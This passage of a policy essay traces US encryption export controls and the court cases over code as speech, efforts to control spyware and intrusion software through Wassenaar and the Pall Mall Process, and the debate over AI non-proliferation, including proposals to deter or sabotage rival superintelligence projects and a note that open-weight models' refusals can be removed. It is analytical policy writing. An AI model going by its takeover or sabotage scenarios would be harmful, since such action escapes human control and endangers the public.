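Clinton moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996, eight months after Karn lost. He explained in the White House's *Memorandum on Encryption Export Policy* (1996) that civilians increasingly used encryption to protect their privacy and that the market for it mattered to the American economy. He also thought Commerce could control these products without harming national security.

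Export rules generally treat technical information more leniently than products, so the treatment of encryption code depended on which of the two it was considered to be. In his White House order, Clinton said that the government had to control encryption software because of its "functional capacity", not because of "any possible informational value". In the memorandum, he added that people could "easily and mechanically" turn source code into code a computer can run. Officials would therefore treat the text of an encryption program as a product, even when its author had written it for a journal.

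The transfer changed encryption's label more than the rules governing it. Clinton's order exempted encryption from the usual duty to consider whether foreigners could get the same thing elsewhere, and it gave the Justice Department a vote on export policy. Posting code on the internet still counted as exporting it unless the author took precautions to keep foreigners out. Clinton also provided for encryption to return to the Munitions List if Congress passed a new export law too weak to control it. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported Bernstein's lawsuit. Its *ITAR, AER, and Encryption Export Archive* described an administration proposal from that September, which included the same transfer, as an attempt to escape three constitutional lawsuits.

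The new rules were also meant to give police access to encrypted communications, a purpose that had little to do with foreign armies. In 1993 the Clinton administration had proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls while two government agencies each held half of every chip's key. Police with a warrant could combine the halves and listen. Nearly every written comment on the proposal opposed it, and in 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the system. Officials then tried to get similar access by bargaining over exports. From late 1996, a company could export 56-bit encryption if it promised that within two years it would build in a way to recover the keys.

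Many companies couldn't afford to make separate versions for Americans and foreigners, so a condition on exports could also shape what Americans used. The case for keeping ciphers from foreign armies doesn't justify using export rules to make Americans easier to wiretap, which needs its own justification.

### Equations, musical scores and machines

Bernstein was a graduate student at Berkeley when he asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle, an encryption method he had invented. Snuffle relied on a hash function, which reduces a message to a short fingerprint. People mostly use hash functions to check that nobody has altered a file, and the Munitions List allowed that use. Snuffle counted as a munition because it used a hash function to keep messages secret. Officials told Bernstein he needed a licence for the source code, a paper with the equations, and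 instructions in plain English.

By the time the case reached the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, the Commerce Department's rules had replaced the old ones. Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for a 2–1 majority, compared source code to mathematicians' equations and economists' graphs. She wrote that cryptographers use it because it is precise and because a colleague can run it to test the method. The government's lawyers hardly disputed this, but argued that code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer without conveying any information to the user.

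Fletcher's first answer was that a computer can't use source code until somebody compiles it, or translates it into machine instructions. This is fairly weak, since compiling is usually a routine step. Her second was that, under the government's argument, "even one drop of 'direct functionality'" would cancel the protection of speech. She pointed out that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and the government could then claim the power to license talking. That objection is stronger now that people get AI models to write and run programs by describing what they want in English.

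Because she had classed the code as speech, she applied the rules for censors that the Supreme Court had set in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about licensing films. Under those rules, a censor must decide within a short, fixed time, court review must be available promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove that suppression is justified. The encryption rules failed on each count. Officials could refuse any export they thought contrary to national security or foreign policy interests, the 90-day limit for decisions no longer applied if they referred an application to the President, and a rejected applicant couldn't go to court. Arms licences aren't expected to come with such safeguards, so treating the code as speech rather than as a weapon did much to decide the case.

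Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that publishing encryption code was closer to conduct than to speech because the overwhelming majority of people use it to protect their communications, not to express anything. He also noted that the rules left scholars free to print their code in articles. The third judge, Myron Bright, sided with Fletcher but accepted that code also has a function that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

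Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his course website. Commerce officials told him that four of his five programs were subject to the rules. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook that contained encryption code, but might need a licence for the same chapter in electronic form. A district judge ruled against him in 1998, finding source code "inherently functional". The Sixth Circuit reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate.

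Martin, by contrast, wrote that the code's function didn't remove its protection as speech, but that a court should consider it when weighing the government's reasons for regulating. National security could outweigh free speech, but officials had to show that the harms were "real, not merely conjectural" and that the rule would reduce them. In Karn's case, Richey had declined to consider whether the rule would reduce the harms.

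The score is a good comparison for showing that something can be speech even if few people can read it. It is less useful for explaining function, because a score does nothing until a musician decides to play it. The punched paper roll of a player piano is a closer match, since it records a tune and also makes the piano play. Governments shouldn't license equations, because officials could use the power to suppress ideas, but they license military equipment because of what foreign forces can do with it. Both reasons apply to Snuffle, so both comparisons hold, and judges have to weigh the reasons against each other, as Martin proposed.

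Classifying code as speech therefore protects it less than supporters sometimes suggest. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court, the Second Circuit, accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unscrambled DVDs. The same problem later came up with hacking tools.

Neither Bernstein's victory nor Junger's ended the controls. The day after the Bernstein ruling, the Justice Department announced in its *Statement on Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Decision in Encryption Case* (1999) that the rules remained "in full effect". In September 1999 the appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew Fletcher's opinion, and the government changed the rules before the rehearing. Junger won in April 2000, three months after that change, and the court sent his case back for a judge to consider the new rules.

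### How the rules came down

The controls loosened in steps, which the Congressional Research Service traces in detail.

| Date | What companies could export |
|---|---|
| Before late 1996 | Generally 40-bit encryption; DES to some banks and to some foreign firms under US control |
| Late 1996 | Any key length with key recovery; 56 bits without it, if the maker promised to add it within two years |
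| 1998 | 56 bits to most countries after one review, with no such promise; stronger products for banks, insurers, medical users and some online merchants |
| January 2000 | After a review, any key length to companies and private people, and retail products to any customer, except in seven countries listed as supporters of terrorism |
| October 2000 | Nearly the same terms for government and private customers in 23 countries, including the European Union |

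The January 2000 rules also let people publish freely available source code without applying for a licence. The next month, Commerce reportedly told Bernstein in writing that he could post Snuffle on his website.

### Terrorists and arms dealers

Officials defended the controls by naming the worst people who might use encryption. Lowell mentioned terrorists and drug smugglers, and Clinton's memorandum mentioned international criminal organisations. In 1999 House committees considered the Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) Act, which would have lifted controls on most encryption exports. Two of the committees added powers to block particular exports that might help people who sexually exploited children. These powers were narrow, because officials would have needed evidence about a specific buyer. A child abuser abroad could also have downloaded PGP anyway. But the amendments brought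 child abuse into a trade bill that mostly concerned ordinary commercial software.

Opponents used the weapons comparison to ridicule the government. Bernstein's lawyer, Cindy Cohn, complained in a court filing that the rules made scientists "register as arms dealers" before they could publish. In 1996 the State Department let travellers take encryption abroad for their own use, and EFF announced that people with laptops no longer had to register "as international arms dealers". The ridicule worked only on people who thought arms dealing was disreputable and carrying a laptop wasn't. Opponents and officials both relied on the moral associations of weapons, but opponents used them against the people who had written the rules.

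They used moral language too. Senator John Ashcroft asked why the government should have the "Orwellian capability to listen at will" to people's communications. Zimmermann reworked a gun owners' slogan into "If privacy is outlawed, only outlaws will have privacy". Fletcher suggested in her opinion that encryption might help people "reclaim some portion of the privacy we have lost", although the ruling didn't depend on this point.

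Some of this looks like moralisation in the psychologists' sense. Dorothy Denning, the one prominent researcher who publicly supported the Clipper chip, "took a huge amount of heat for it", according to an interview that Foley cites. Foley also describes a chart from a 1998 article that compared proposed rules with those the government adopted. The proposals swung widely, reflecting convictions the article called "almost religious". Meanwhile, the export rules loosened slowly and the rules on domestic use stayed the same.

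People who moralise an issue tend to refuse trade-offs, but officials and companies spent years bargaining over whether to allow 40-bit or 56-bit keys and over exemptions that went first to banks and then to insurers. We can't tell from the record of the rules whether the people who made those deals held weaker moral views than the ones who gave the speeches, or felt just as strongly but bargained because they had products to sell or an agency to run.

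The moral claims on both sides also rested on facts that people could check. Terrorists can hide their plans with encryption, and governments can abuse wiretaps. Neither fact establishes whether export licensing would have made much difference to terrorists, or how much privacy Americans lost because of it.

### What decided the outcome

On September 16, 1999, the White House announced that it would remove nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption. The *New York Times* called this a "reversal" and reported that the Justice Department, the FBI and the intelligence agencies had opposed it. By then, courts, companies, foreign competitors and Congress had all been adding to the pressure to loosen export controls, so it is hard to separate their effects.

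The National Academies report gave opponents a respectable authority to cite. It recommended that no law should bar anyone from making, selling or using any form of encryption within the United States, but it favoured relaxing export controls gradually, not abolishing them. It also concluded that people could reasonably debate encryption policy without classified information, which weakened the argument that only insiders could judge it. Vice President Al Gore described the 1996 transfer as "broadly consistent" with the report's recommendations. He may have said this partly to present a decision the administration wanted anyway in a better light, since the committee had not endorsed the administration's plans for key recovery.

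Companies complained that they were losing sales or had to make weaker versions of their products for foreigners. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute put the likely losses at $35 billion to $95 billion over five years. The wide range suggests a rough estimate, but firms lobbied without an exact figure. SAFE eventually had 258 sponsors, a majority of the House of Representatives. It never became law, partly because the House committees responsible for defence and intelligence had produced much stricter versions. Still, the administration could see that Congress might act if the administration didn't.

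The evidence that encryption was available abroad also improved. A George Washington University report in June 1999 found more than 500 foreign companies making or distributing encryption products in nearly 70 countries, and judged the products comparable in quality to American ones. The NSA may have known of weaknesses in some of them, as the history of Crypto AG suggests, but the American controls would have kept much of their value only if the agency could read messages encrypted with a great many of them. That August, one of the President's advisory committees urged the government to "recognize market realities" and allow exports of mass-market products with 128-bit keys.

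The changes themselves are the best clue to what mattered most, and they suggest it was trade rather than free speech. In 1998, eight months before Bernstein won his appeal, the administration favoured banks, insurers, medical users and online merchants. Concern for free speech would not explain that choice, since an insurer has no better claim to publish code than a student does. The January 2000 rules freed finished retail products, which Fletcher had carefully distinguished from the flow of scientific ideas. Even if the government had lost for good in court, it could have exempted source code and continued to license products.

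The speech argument most likely led to the exception for freely available source code, while trade and foreign competition led the government to loosen controls on sales. The exception did much of what Bernstein had asked for, and it arrived while a larger panel of judges was waiting to rehear his case. Officials probably gave way on published code to avoid a ruling that would bind them in future. The lawsuits also made the controls more expensive to defend and kept them in the news. This explanation is an inference from the timing and scope of the rules, and internal government records could change it.

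Kehl and colleagues, who argue for strong encryption, describe the result as a victory for a coalition of companies, privacy groups and technical experts, and believe events have proved the coalition right. The growth of online banking and shopping supports their view, as does a flaw that researchers found in 2015. Some servers and devices still accepted the weak "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, and attackers could force a connection to use one, crack it within hours, and steal passwords. The old controls had endangered people who had nothing to do with foreign intelligence.

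It is much harder to check whether the government's fears came true, because intelligence agencies rarely publish what they failed to read. The NSA found other ways to collect information, as Edward Snowden's disclosures showed in 2013. Police access also remained in dispute. Foley quotes the computer scientist Peter Denning, Dorothy Denning's husband, as saying of the argument against encryption that "we never found a good solution to it". By 2015 the FBI was again asking technology companies for access to encrypted messages, a request that did not depend on calling encryption a munition.

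### What the United States still controls

Encryption for military or intelligence use is still on the Munitions List. Commercial encryption is still on the Commerce Department's list as a dual-use item, but companies can export most of it without an individual licence, although in some cases they must submit the product for review or report their sales. They generally need a licence to send it to embargoed countries or to sell some sensitive products, such as powerful network equipment, to many foreign governments. Most published source code is outside the rules, but people who publish code for non-standard ciphers must notify the government by email.

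## Hacking and spying tools under arms-control rules

In the encryption dispute, US officials defended arms rules for software while civil-liberties groups fought them. In the 2010s, human-rights groups asked governments to put hacking and spying tools under similar rules, after learning that Western companies were selling these tools to authoritarian governments.

### The trade and the campaign against it

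In August 2011, during the Arab Spring, Bloomberg reported that interrogators in Bahrain had beaten an activist and questioned him about transcripts of his own text messages, obtained with European-made equipment. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025), a paper for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), also cites reports of Western companies' work in Libya and Syria. Some of the products intercepted messages on a telephone or internet network. Others were spyware, which is software secretly installed on a phone or computer to monitor it remotely and sometimes control it. Spyware became more valuable as encryption spread, because it can read a message before the phone encrypts it.

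SIPRI counted 188 companies in 31 countries that make spyware or related tools, about half of them in Europe. British intelligence has estimated that about 100 countries have bought hacking tools or services from private suppliers (Panagiotopoulos, 2026, *Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?*).

Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, Privacy International and four other organisations launched the Coalition Against Unlawful Surveillance Exports (CAUSE) in April 2014, taking much of their vocabulary from arms control. Amnesty International's *What is the CAUSE?* (2014) says the coalition wanted strict trade controls to stop the "proliferation" of surveillance technology. In December the coalition wrote to the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement. Amnesty International's announcement of the letter, *Arms exporters urged to stop surveillance equipment becoming tools of repression*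 (2014), addressed those governments as sellers of arms. RESET's article about the campaign, *Not a Lost CAUSE*, had "Digital Arms War" in its headline but acknowledged that people also use some of these tools to track criminals and manage spam. Such language was still in use in December 2025, when Google's security analysts wrote that Intellexa, the group of companies behind the Predator spyware, "continues selling digital weapons".

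In Amnesty International's *Coalition Against Unlawful Surveillance Exports (CAUSE)*, Ara Marcen Naval, who worked on arms control for Amnesty, said the coalition had documented cases in which surveillance technology helped governments "to imprison and torture their critics". Her moral argument compares the software company to an arms dealer and the secret police to the dealer's customer. It rests on the principle that nobody should knowingly help a torturer, whether or not the product is a weapon. To be consistent, a government that won't license rifles for a regime likely to shoot protesters should also stop a company from helping that regime find them.

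That reason applies much better to spyware than to a published encryption program. A spyware company knows who its customer is and can read reports about how he treats his opponents. It also usually has to keep supplying him with new exploits as software makers fix the old flaws. Because it can stop helping him after the sale, it has more control than an arms dealer has once the rifles have shipped.

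Spyware may be more comparable to torture equipment than to arms. Since 2006 the European Union has banned the export of goods whose only practical use is torture or execution, and has required a licence for others that police might abuse, such as pepper spray. These rules address how officials treat people in their custody, which was also the coalition's concern, while many arms rules address the military balance between countries. Spyware would require a licence, like pepper spray, because police also use it against organised crime.

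### How the 2013 entry caught the people who fix flaws

Wassenaar members agreed in December 2013 to control network surveillance systems and products related to "intrusion software", but they put both on the dual-use list rather than the munitions list. Members have agreed that a country exporting weapons should consider whether the buyer might use them to violate human rights. Bromley and Brockmann (2026) point out in *Good Practice Guide on Applying Export Controls to Transfers of Commercial Cyber* that there is no equivalent recommendation for dual-use goods. Campaigners for these controls therefore won a licensing requirement but not the human rights recommendation, which was the part of the arms rules that best matched their complaint.

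The US Commerce Department reproduced the definition in a draft rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2015). Intrusion software is software specially designed or modified to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's "protective countermeasures". It must also do one of two things:

- extract data from the device, or alter data on it
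- change the normal path of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside.

Spyware fits the definition, but so does the ordinary work of a security researcher. Suppose she finds a flaw in a web browser. The browser runs in a sandbox, a protective countermeasure that keeps a fault in one program from reaching the rest of the computer. To prove that the flaw is serious, she writes an exploit that escapes the sandbox and makes the computer do something harmless, such as open its calculator. Her exploit meets the definition in the same way a thief's would, because it defeats a countermeasure and makes a program follow outside instructions.

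The entry controlled systems and software specially designed to generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, along with the "technology", or know-how, required to develop intrusion software. It did not control intrusion software itself, so a dissident could carry an infected phone across a border without exporting anything on the list. A company that runs spyware for a police force needs the controlled products, but so does a penetration tester hired by a bank to break into its network and report the weak points. A researcher who explains an exploit to a colleague abroad is passing on know-how.

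In its draft rule, published on May 20, 2015, the Commerce Department wrote that the controls would include penetration-testing products and "proprietary research" on flaws and how to exploit them. Exporters would need a licence for every country except Canada. Officials would look favourably on sales to certain business partners and a few allied governments, and would judge the rest case by case, with human rights among the considerations. They would normally refuse anything that contained a rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence, or that could use zero-day exploits. But these exploits rely on flaws that the software's maker hasn't yet had a chance to repair, which are the flaws researchers most need to report.

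US export rules generally exempt published information. Under the draft, a researcher might therefore have needed a licence to explain an exploit privately to the foreign company that could fix the flaw, but not to publish it where criminals could see it. Researchers usually report flaws privately first so that criminals don't learn of them before a fix is ready.

Commerce officials admitted they didn't know what effect the rule would have, and asked whether it would harm legitimate research. They received almost 300 comments, which they summarised six years later in the Federal Register's *Information Security Controls* (2021). Many commenters thought the entries were too broad and inaccurately described the products they were meant to cover. Others objected to the burden of licensing transactions that improve security, or warned that the control on know-how could cripple research. Bratus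 (2015), a security researcher at Dartmouth College, called the language "overbroad, vague" and predicted that it would damage the American companies and researchers who defend networks. He thought the department's attempt to clarify it had fixed neither problem.

Privacy International, one of the groups behind the campaign, agreed with part of this. In *US Publishes Proposed Rules Implementing 2013 Wassenaar Agreements*, it notes that the draft lacked "strong and clear protections" for security research and urges researchers and lawyers to comment. Its campaigners could condemn sales to torturers and still object to a rule that also covered other people.

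### The repair

The United States didn't adopt the draft. Its negotiators returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017, and the members published new wording in December 2017.

| What somebody sends abroad | 2013 wording | 2017 wording |
|---|---|---|
| Software for running spyware on other people's phones | Covered | Covered |
| A private explanation of an exploit, to people who can fix the flaw | Covered | Exempt as "vulnerability disclosure" |
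| The same explanation, to a team dealing with an attack | Covered | Exempt as "cyber incident response" |
| A program that only installs basic updates | Arguably covered | Exempt |
| A testing product that builds and delivers exploits | Covered | Covered |

The Commerce Department dealt with much of the last row in October 2021, when it created an exception that lets companies send the listed products to most countries without a licence. The exception excludes many government customers in countries on certain US lists of concern, and a smaller set of private ones. It also excludes any sale where the exporter has reason to know that someone will use the product to interfere with a computer system "without authorization" from its owner or operator.

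The second limit distinguishes a penetration tester, who has the bank's permission, from a thief. No description of the code could make that distinction. Police don't ask a suspect's permission to read his phone, so on its face the exception doesn't cover spyware sold to any police force. The seller then has to apply for a licence, and officials can ask who the buyer is.

The limit on government buyers fits spyware less well, because the country lists behind it reflect concerns such as nuclear, chemical and missile proliferation, which have little to do with whether a country's police spy on journalists. The lists include Israel and Taiwan but leave out Poland, Hungary and Greece, where Panagiotopoulos says significant abuse of spyware has occurred.

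Officials announced the rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Tightens Export Controls on Items Used in Surveillance of Private Citizens* (2021), whose title uses language the campaigners could have used. The logistics company Mohawk Global reported that officials then postponed the rule's start to March 7, 2022, more than eight years after Wassenaar members had agreed on the original entry.

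### Judging the sale and listing the tool

These problems don't show that the campaigners were wrong about the sellers. A company that supplies spyware to a government it knows will use the results to torture people deserves blame, even if officials describe the product badly. The difficulty came from turning a judgement about a sale into an entry on a control list. The sale is wrong because of who the customer is and what he plans to do, but the list describes technical features, many of which spyware shares with penetration testers' tools.

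Control lists are still useful, because a company that must apply for a licence leaves a record of what it sells and to whom. Bromley and Maletta credit export controls with preventing some harmful exports and making it possible to prosecute firms that evade them. According to Bromley and Brockmann, at least 22 countries outside both Wassenaar and the EU, including Israel, apply the dual-use list of one or the other. But a product that falls just short of a list's technical thresholds may escape control, as some tools for extracting data from phones reportedly have.

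The EU has borrowed more selectively from its arms rules. Its members must apply the criteria for arms exports when a company wants to sell dual-use goods to a foreign army or security force. They consider the buyer's human-rights record and refuse the licence if there is a "clear risk" that the buyer might use the product for internal repression. Since 2021 the EU has also had a catch-all rule that can require a licence for unlisted surveillance products if the buyer may use them for repression or serious abuses. Both rules require the buyer to be examined, as in arms exports, and the catch-all does not require a perfect technical definition of the product. However, SIPRI found that EU governments had made only limited use of the catch-all.

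### Stolen exploits and stolen missiles

In May 2017 a program called WannaCry locked computers around the world, including those of British hospitals, and demanded payment in Bitcoin. It used exploits stolen from the NSA. Two days after the attack began, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017) that the equivalent with conventional weapons would be the US military "having some of its Tomahawk missiles stolen". He wanted governments to follow the same rules in cyberspace that they follow for physical weapons.

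The comparison is a good argument for imposing duties on whoever keeps a stockpile. An army should guard its missiles and, if thieves take some, warn the people in danger. An agency that stores exploits has the same duties because it too has chosen to keep something that could hurt strangers if it got out. The *Washington Post* reported that the NSA alerted Microsoft to the flaw after learning of the theft.

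Microsoft released a patch on March 14, two months before the attack. Computers that had it were safe from that exploit, but no update can protect a city from Tomahawk missiles. Smith acknowledged that customers shared responsibility for keeping their systems current, and that updating can be hard for large organisations. Stealing an exploit also differs from stealing a missile because the thief takes only a copy, so the agency may not notice and can't get the copies back.

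Smith also called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would require governments to report flaws to software makers instead of stockpiling, selling or exploiting them. The missile comparison doesn't support this. People who hear that an army has lost some missiles may demand better locks, but few would expect it to hand over the rest of its arsenal. His case for reporting is stronger without the comparison. A Tomahawk in a depot doesn't make a country's own citizens more vulnerable to other attackers, but an agency that keeps a flaw secret to use against enemies leaves its own citizens' computers open to anyone else who finds it.

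Intelligence agencies fairly reply that some flaws are hard for others to find and valuable for watching terrorists or hostile governments. In November 2017 the White House published a procedure for weighing these interests one flaw at a time. A comparison with missiles can't guide these decisions, because they depend on how many people use the program and how soon somebody else is likely to find the flaw.

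Microsoft had an interest in the comparison because it directed attention to the NSA and away from Microsoft's own flawed software. Smith did write, though, that Microsoft had "the first responsibility" to deal with such problems.

### Blacklisting the sellers

Two weeks after announcing the 2021 rule, the Commerce Department acted more directly by adding NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. It also listed Candiru, another spyware company, and two other firms. According to ITPro's *US sanctions Israeli NSO Group for selling spyware*, American companies now needed a licence to do business with the four firms, which threatened NSO's access to American technology. US officials don't decide which foreign police forces may buy Pegasus from Israel, but they could make it harder for NSO to build the spyware.

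Tech Policy Press lists other measures that followed. In March 2023 President Biden restricted the US government's use of commercial spyware, and his administration later imposed visa bans and financial sanctions on people in the trade. The administration put Intellexa on the Entity List in July 2023, according to The Record, and in 2024 imposed sanctions on people and companies connected with Intellexa. In December 2024 an American judge found NSO liable for hacking about 1,400 devices through WhatsApp.

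None of this required officials to define intrusion software. They acted against a company because of what it had sold and what its customers had done, so a researcher who reported browser flaws had no reason to worry. But blacklisting usually comes after the abuse, and a company can reorganise. Google's analysts found in December 2025 that Intellexa had "adapted, evaded restrictions" and was still in business.

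A new administration can also change course quickly. On December 30, 2025, the Treasury lifted sanctions on three of the seven people it had linked to Intellexa. *US Lifts Sanctions on Trio Accused of Work on ‘Predator’ Spyware* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) describes this as a partial reversal of the first US sanctions over spyware misuse. In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter, five senators complained that the Treasury had given Congress no justification, and quoted Google's phrase about digital weapons. Michigan Public (2026) reported that by May the Trump administration had also temporarily revived an immigration agency's contract with the spyware company Paragon. The restrictions on NSO were still in place, but privacy advocates feared the company would persuade the administration to lift them.

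Wassenaar has the opposite weakness. Its members change the lists by consensus, which prevents a single government from removing an entry but also lets any member block a new one. Russia is a member, and Bromley and Maletta doubt that Wassenaar can lead on new controls in the current international climate.

### The Pall Mall Process

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to address the "proliferation and irresponsible use" of commercial hacking tools and services. "Proliferation" is an arms-control term and suggests keeping the tools from new holders, which is difficult if about 100 countries have already bought them. "Irresponsible use" implies that some use is responsible. The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is voluntary. The 27 countries that have signed it, including the United States, promise, among other things, to use export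 controls where applicable.

On November 11, 2026, governments in the process adopted guidelines for the companies themselves. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that 14 governments endorsed them at a conference that 43 countries attended. Under the guidelines, companies should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, monitor for abuse, and halt sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. The guidelines carry no penalties, so any pressure to comply will have to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

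This is close to what the campaigners of 2014 wanted to ask about each sale, but it isn't binding. Starks (2026) reports in *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process* that Access Now, a digital-rights group, had argued for mandatory kill switches to disable misused tools. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a think tank, told Starks that earlier drafts had emphasized national security and proliferation more, and that the negotiators had moved towards a better balance with human rights.

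Fionnuala Ní Aoláin, a former UN human-rights expert, raised a more basic objection, telling Panagiotopoulos that the process moves from denying the use of spyware to "an embrace of use". Comparing spyware to conventional arms may make that outcome more likely, because governments regard buying arms as normal and regulate the trade so that it can continue. A campaigner who wants spyware abolished would do better to compare it to nerve gas, but would then have to explain why police should never use it, even against a kidnapper.

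The Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026* reports little evidence so far that any signatory of the states' code has changed how it handles these tools. Israel and India, where important suppliers are based, have not joined. Alexandra Paulus, a security researcher in Berlin, thinks the code needs a way to hold governments to account. She doubts that they will accept one, because many, especially those with weaker intelligence agencies, consider the hacking tools they buy important to their security.

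## Should AI be kept from spreading, like nuclear weapons?

The Pall Mall Process came too late to keep hacking tools from spreading widely, but far fewer organisations can build the most capable AI models. Some people therefore think there is still time to limit the spread of advanced AI, as governments did with nuclear weapons after 1945.

### The argument in four premises

The case for non-proliferation goes like this:

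1. Advanced AI could cause harm on the scale of nuclear weapons.
2. The more people and governments have it, the more likely that harm becomes.
3. Governments can limit its spread by controlling a few things, mainly AI chips and model weights.
4. Limiting the spread would prevent enough harm to justify the costs.

If all four premises are true, governments should keep the most advanced AI from spreading. The first three are forecasts. The fourth also requires a judgement about how much freedom and progress people should give up for safety. The differences critics often list between an AI model and a bomb matter here only if they make one of the premises less likely to be true.

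Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, made an ambitious version of this case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks. The paper argues that governments should keep dangerous AI from terrorists by tracking advanced chips, stopping smugglers and protecting model weights from theft. But great powers are already building advanced AI, so the paper argues that they should deter one another from using it to seize control of the world. This makes the third premise easier to defend, because the plan could work even if China kept building models as good as America's.

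### Is the danger that large?

In May 2023 hundreds of leading figures in AI signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Today's AI Threat* objects that this suggests sudden destruction. It compares AI instead to nuclear winter, the global cooling and famine that might follow a nuclear war, because AI is already disrupting society gradually through disinformation and polarisation. If that is the main danger, non-proliferation targets the wrong models, since anyone can already use an old, free model to write false news stories. But gradual damage doesn't rule out a sudden disaster.

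In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn take seriously the worry that AI could help unskilled people make weapons of mass destruction, though in June 2025 they thought it uncertain whether the danger was real or hypothetical. They also point out that more physics PhDs would make it easier for a country to build such weapons, and nobody regulates degrees as weapons. Britain comes close by requiring many foreign postgraduates in sensitive subjects to get government approval. A physicist can also refuse to help a murderer and can advise only a few people at a time, whereas anyone can copy an open-weight model and remove its refusals.

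The evidence on biology has grown since then, but it is still mixed. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Those models are now old, and in *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic treated a newer one as having reached its risk threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, though not for novel ones. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan stress in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that even with good advice, an attacker would still need materials, equipment and practical skill.

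The critics' position on hacking has weakened. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that better tools for finding software flaws tend to help defenders. Their newer essay gives the example of fuzzers, programs that feed odd inputs to other software until something breaks. Fuzzers have been better than people at finding flaws for years, anyone can download them, and defenders have made the best use of them. But a fuzzer mostly finds where a program breaks. Somebody then has to build an exploit, and Claude Mythos Preview made its clearest advance in that skill.

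So the first premise looks more plausible than it did when these critics began writing. It still depends mainly on forecasts about future models, because no AI system has yet done anything comparable to destroying a city.

### More holders and no first bomb

The second premise, that more holders means more risk, is more convincing for biology than for hacking. If a model could guide a novice through making a deadly virus, one bad user among millions might be enough, and the good users couldn't easily undo the damage. With software, though, each additional defender with a capable model can find and repair some of the flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that having few holders is also dangerous. When thousands of products rely on the same model, an attacker who finds one weakness can exploit all of them, much as worms spread through the world's Windows computers in the 2000s.

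Horowitz and Kahn raise a different problem. Even one old, crude nuclear weapon changes how other countries treat its owner, so there is an obvious event to prevent. AI, like aircraft or engines, gains value by degrees, and a country with the second-best model still has most of the benefits.

This objection shows that non-proliferation can't have as clear a goal for AI as it has for nuclear weapons, but limiting the spread may still be worthwhile. If danger grows gradually, so does the value of delay, and a government can set a limit on a gradual scale, as it does with speed limits. Getting rivals to agree on the limit is difficult because nothing about the technology makes one number the obvious choice.

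Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, place the decisive threshold at the point where AI systems do AI research with no human help, each generation designing the next. A country that reached this point could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one. Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence might give its first owner a lasting advantage, but consider the idea ambiguous and unproven.

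### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, the deterrence part of *Superintelligence Strategy*, depends on that threshold. It is modeled on the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to start a nuclear war because the other would have destroyed it in return.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that if only one country had superintelligence, it might invent weapons that made its rivals' nuclear arsenals useless, and the rivals couldn't rely on its promises. In their account, the rivals would therefore want to disable the project before it succeeded. They probably could, because the data centres are too big and hot to hide underground easily, AI companies guard their secrets badly, and the supply of advanced chips is easy to disrupt. Each country would know this and so would not try for dominance.

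Michael Mazarr, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, doubts that the threat is believable. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Others doubt that a rival would know when to act. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* criticises the lack of a clear red line, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that another country's progress is hard to observe. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that the plan assumes outsiders can detect some level of progress early enough to stop what comes next.

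Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without exact red lines. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack on the country's infrastructure with nuclear force, though they haven't said how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested them. But everyone would notice if the power grid went down, whereas a company might hand its research over to AI gradually and in private, and its own staff might disagree about when people stopped contributing anything that mattered. A rival may be more cautious if it doesn't know how a country will respond, but a country that can't tell whether its rival has crossed the line could start a war by mistake.

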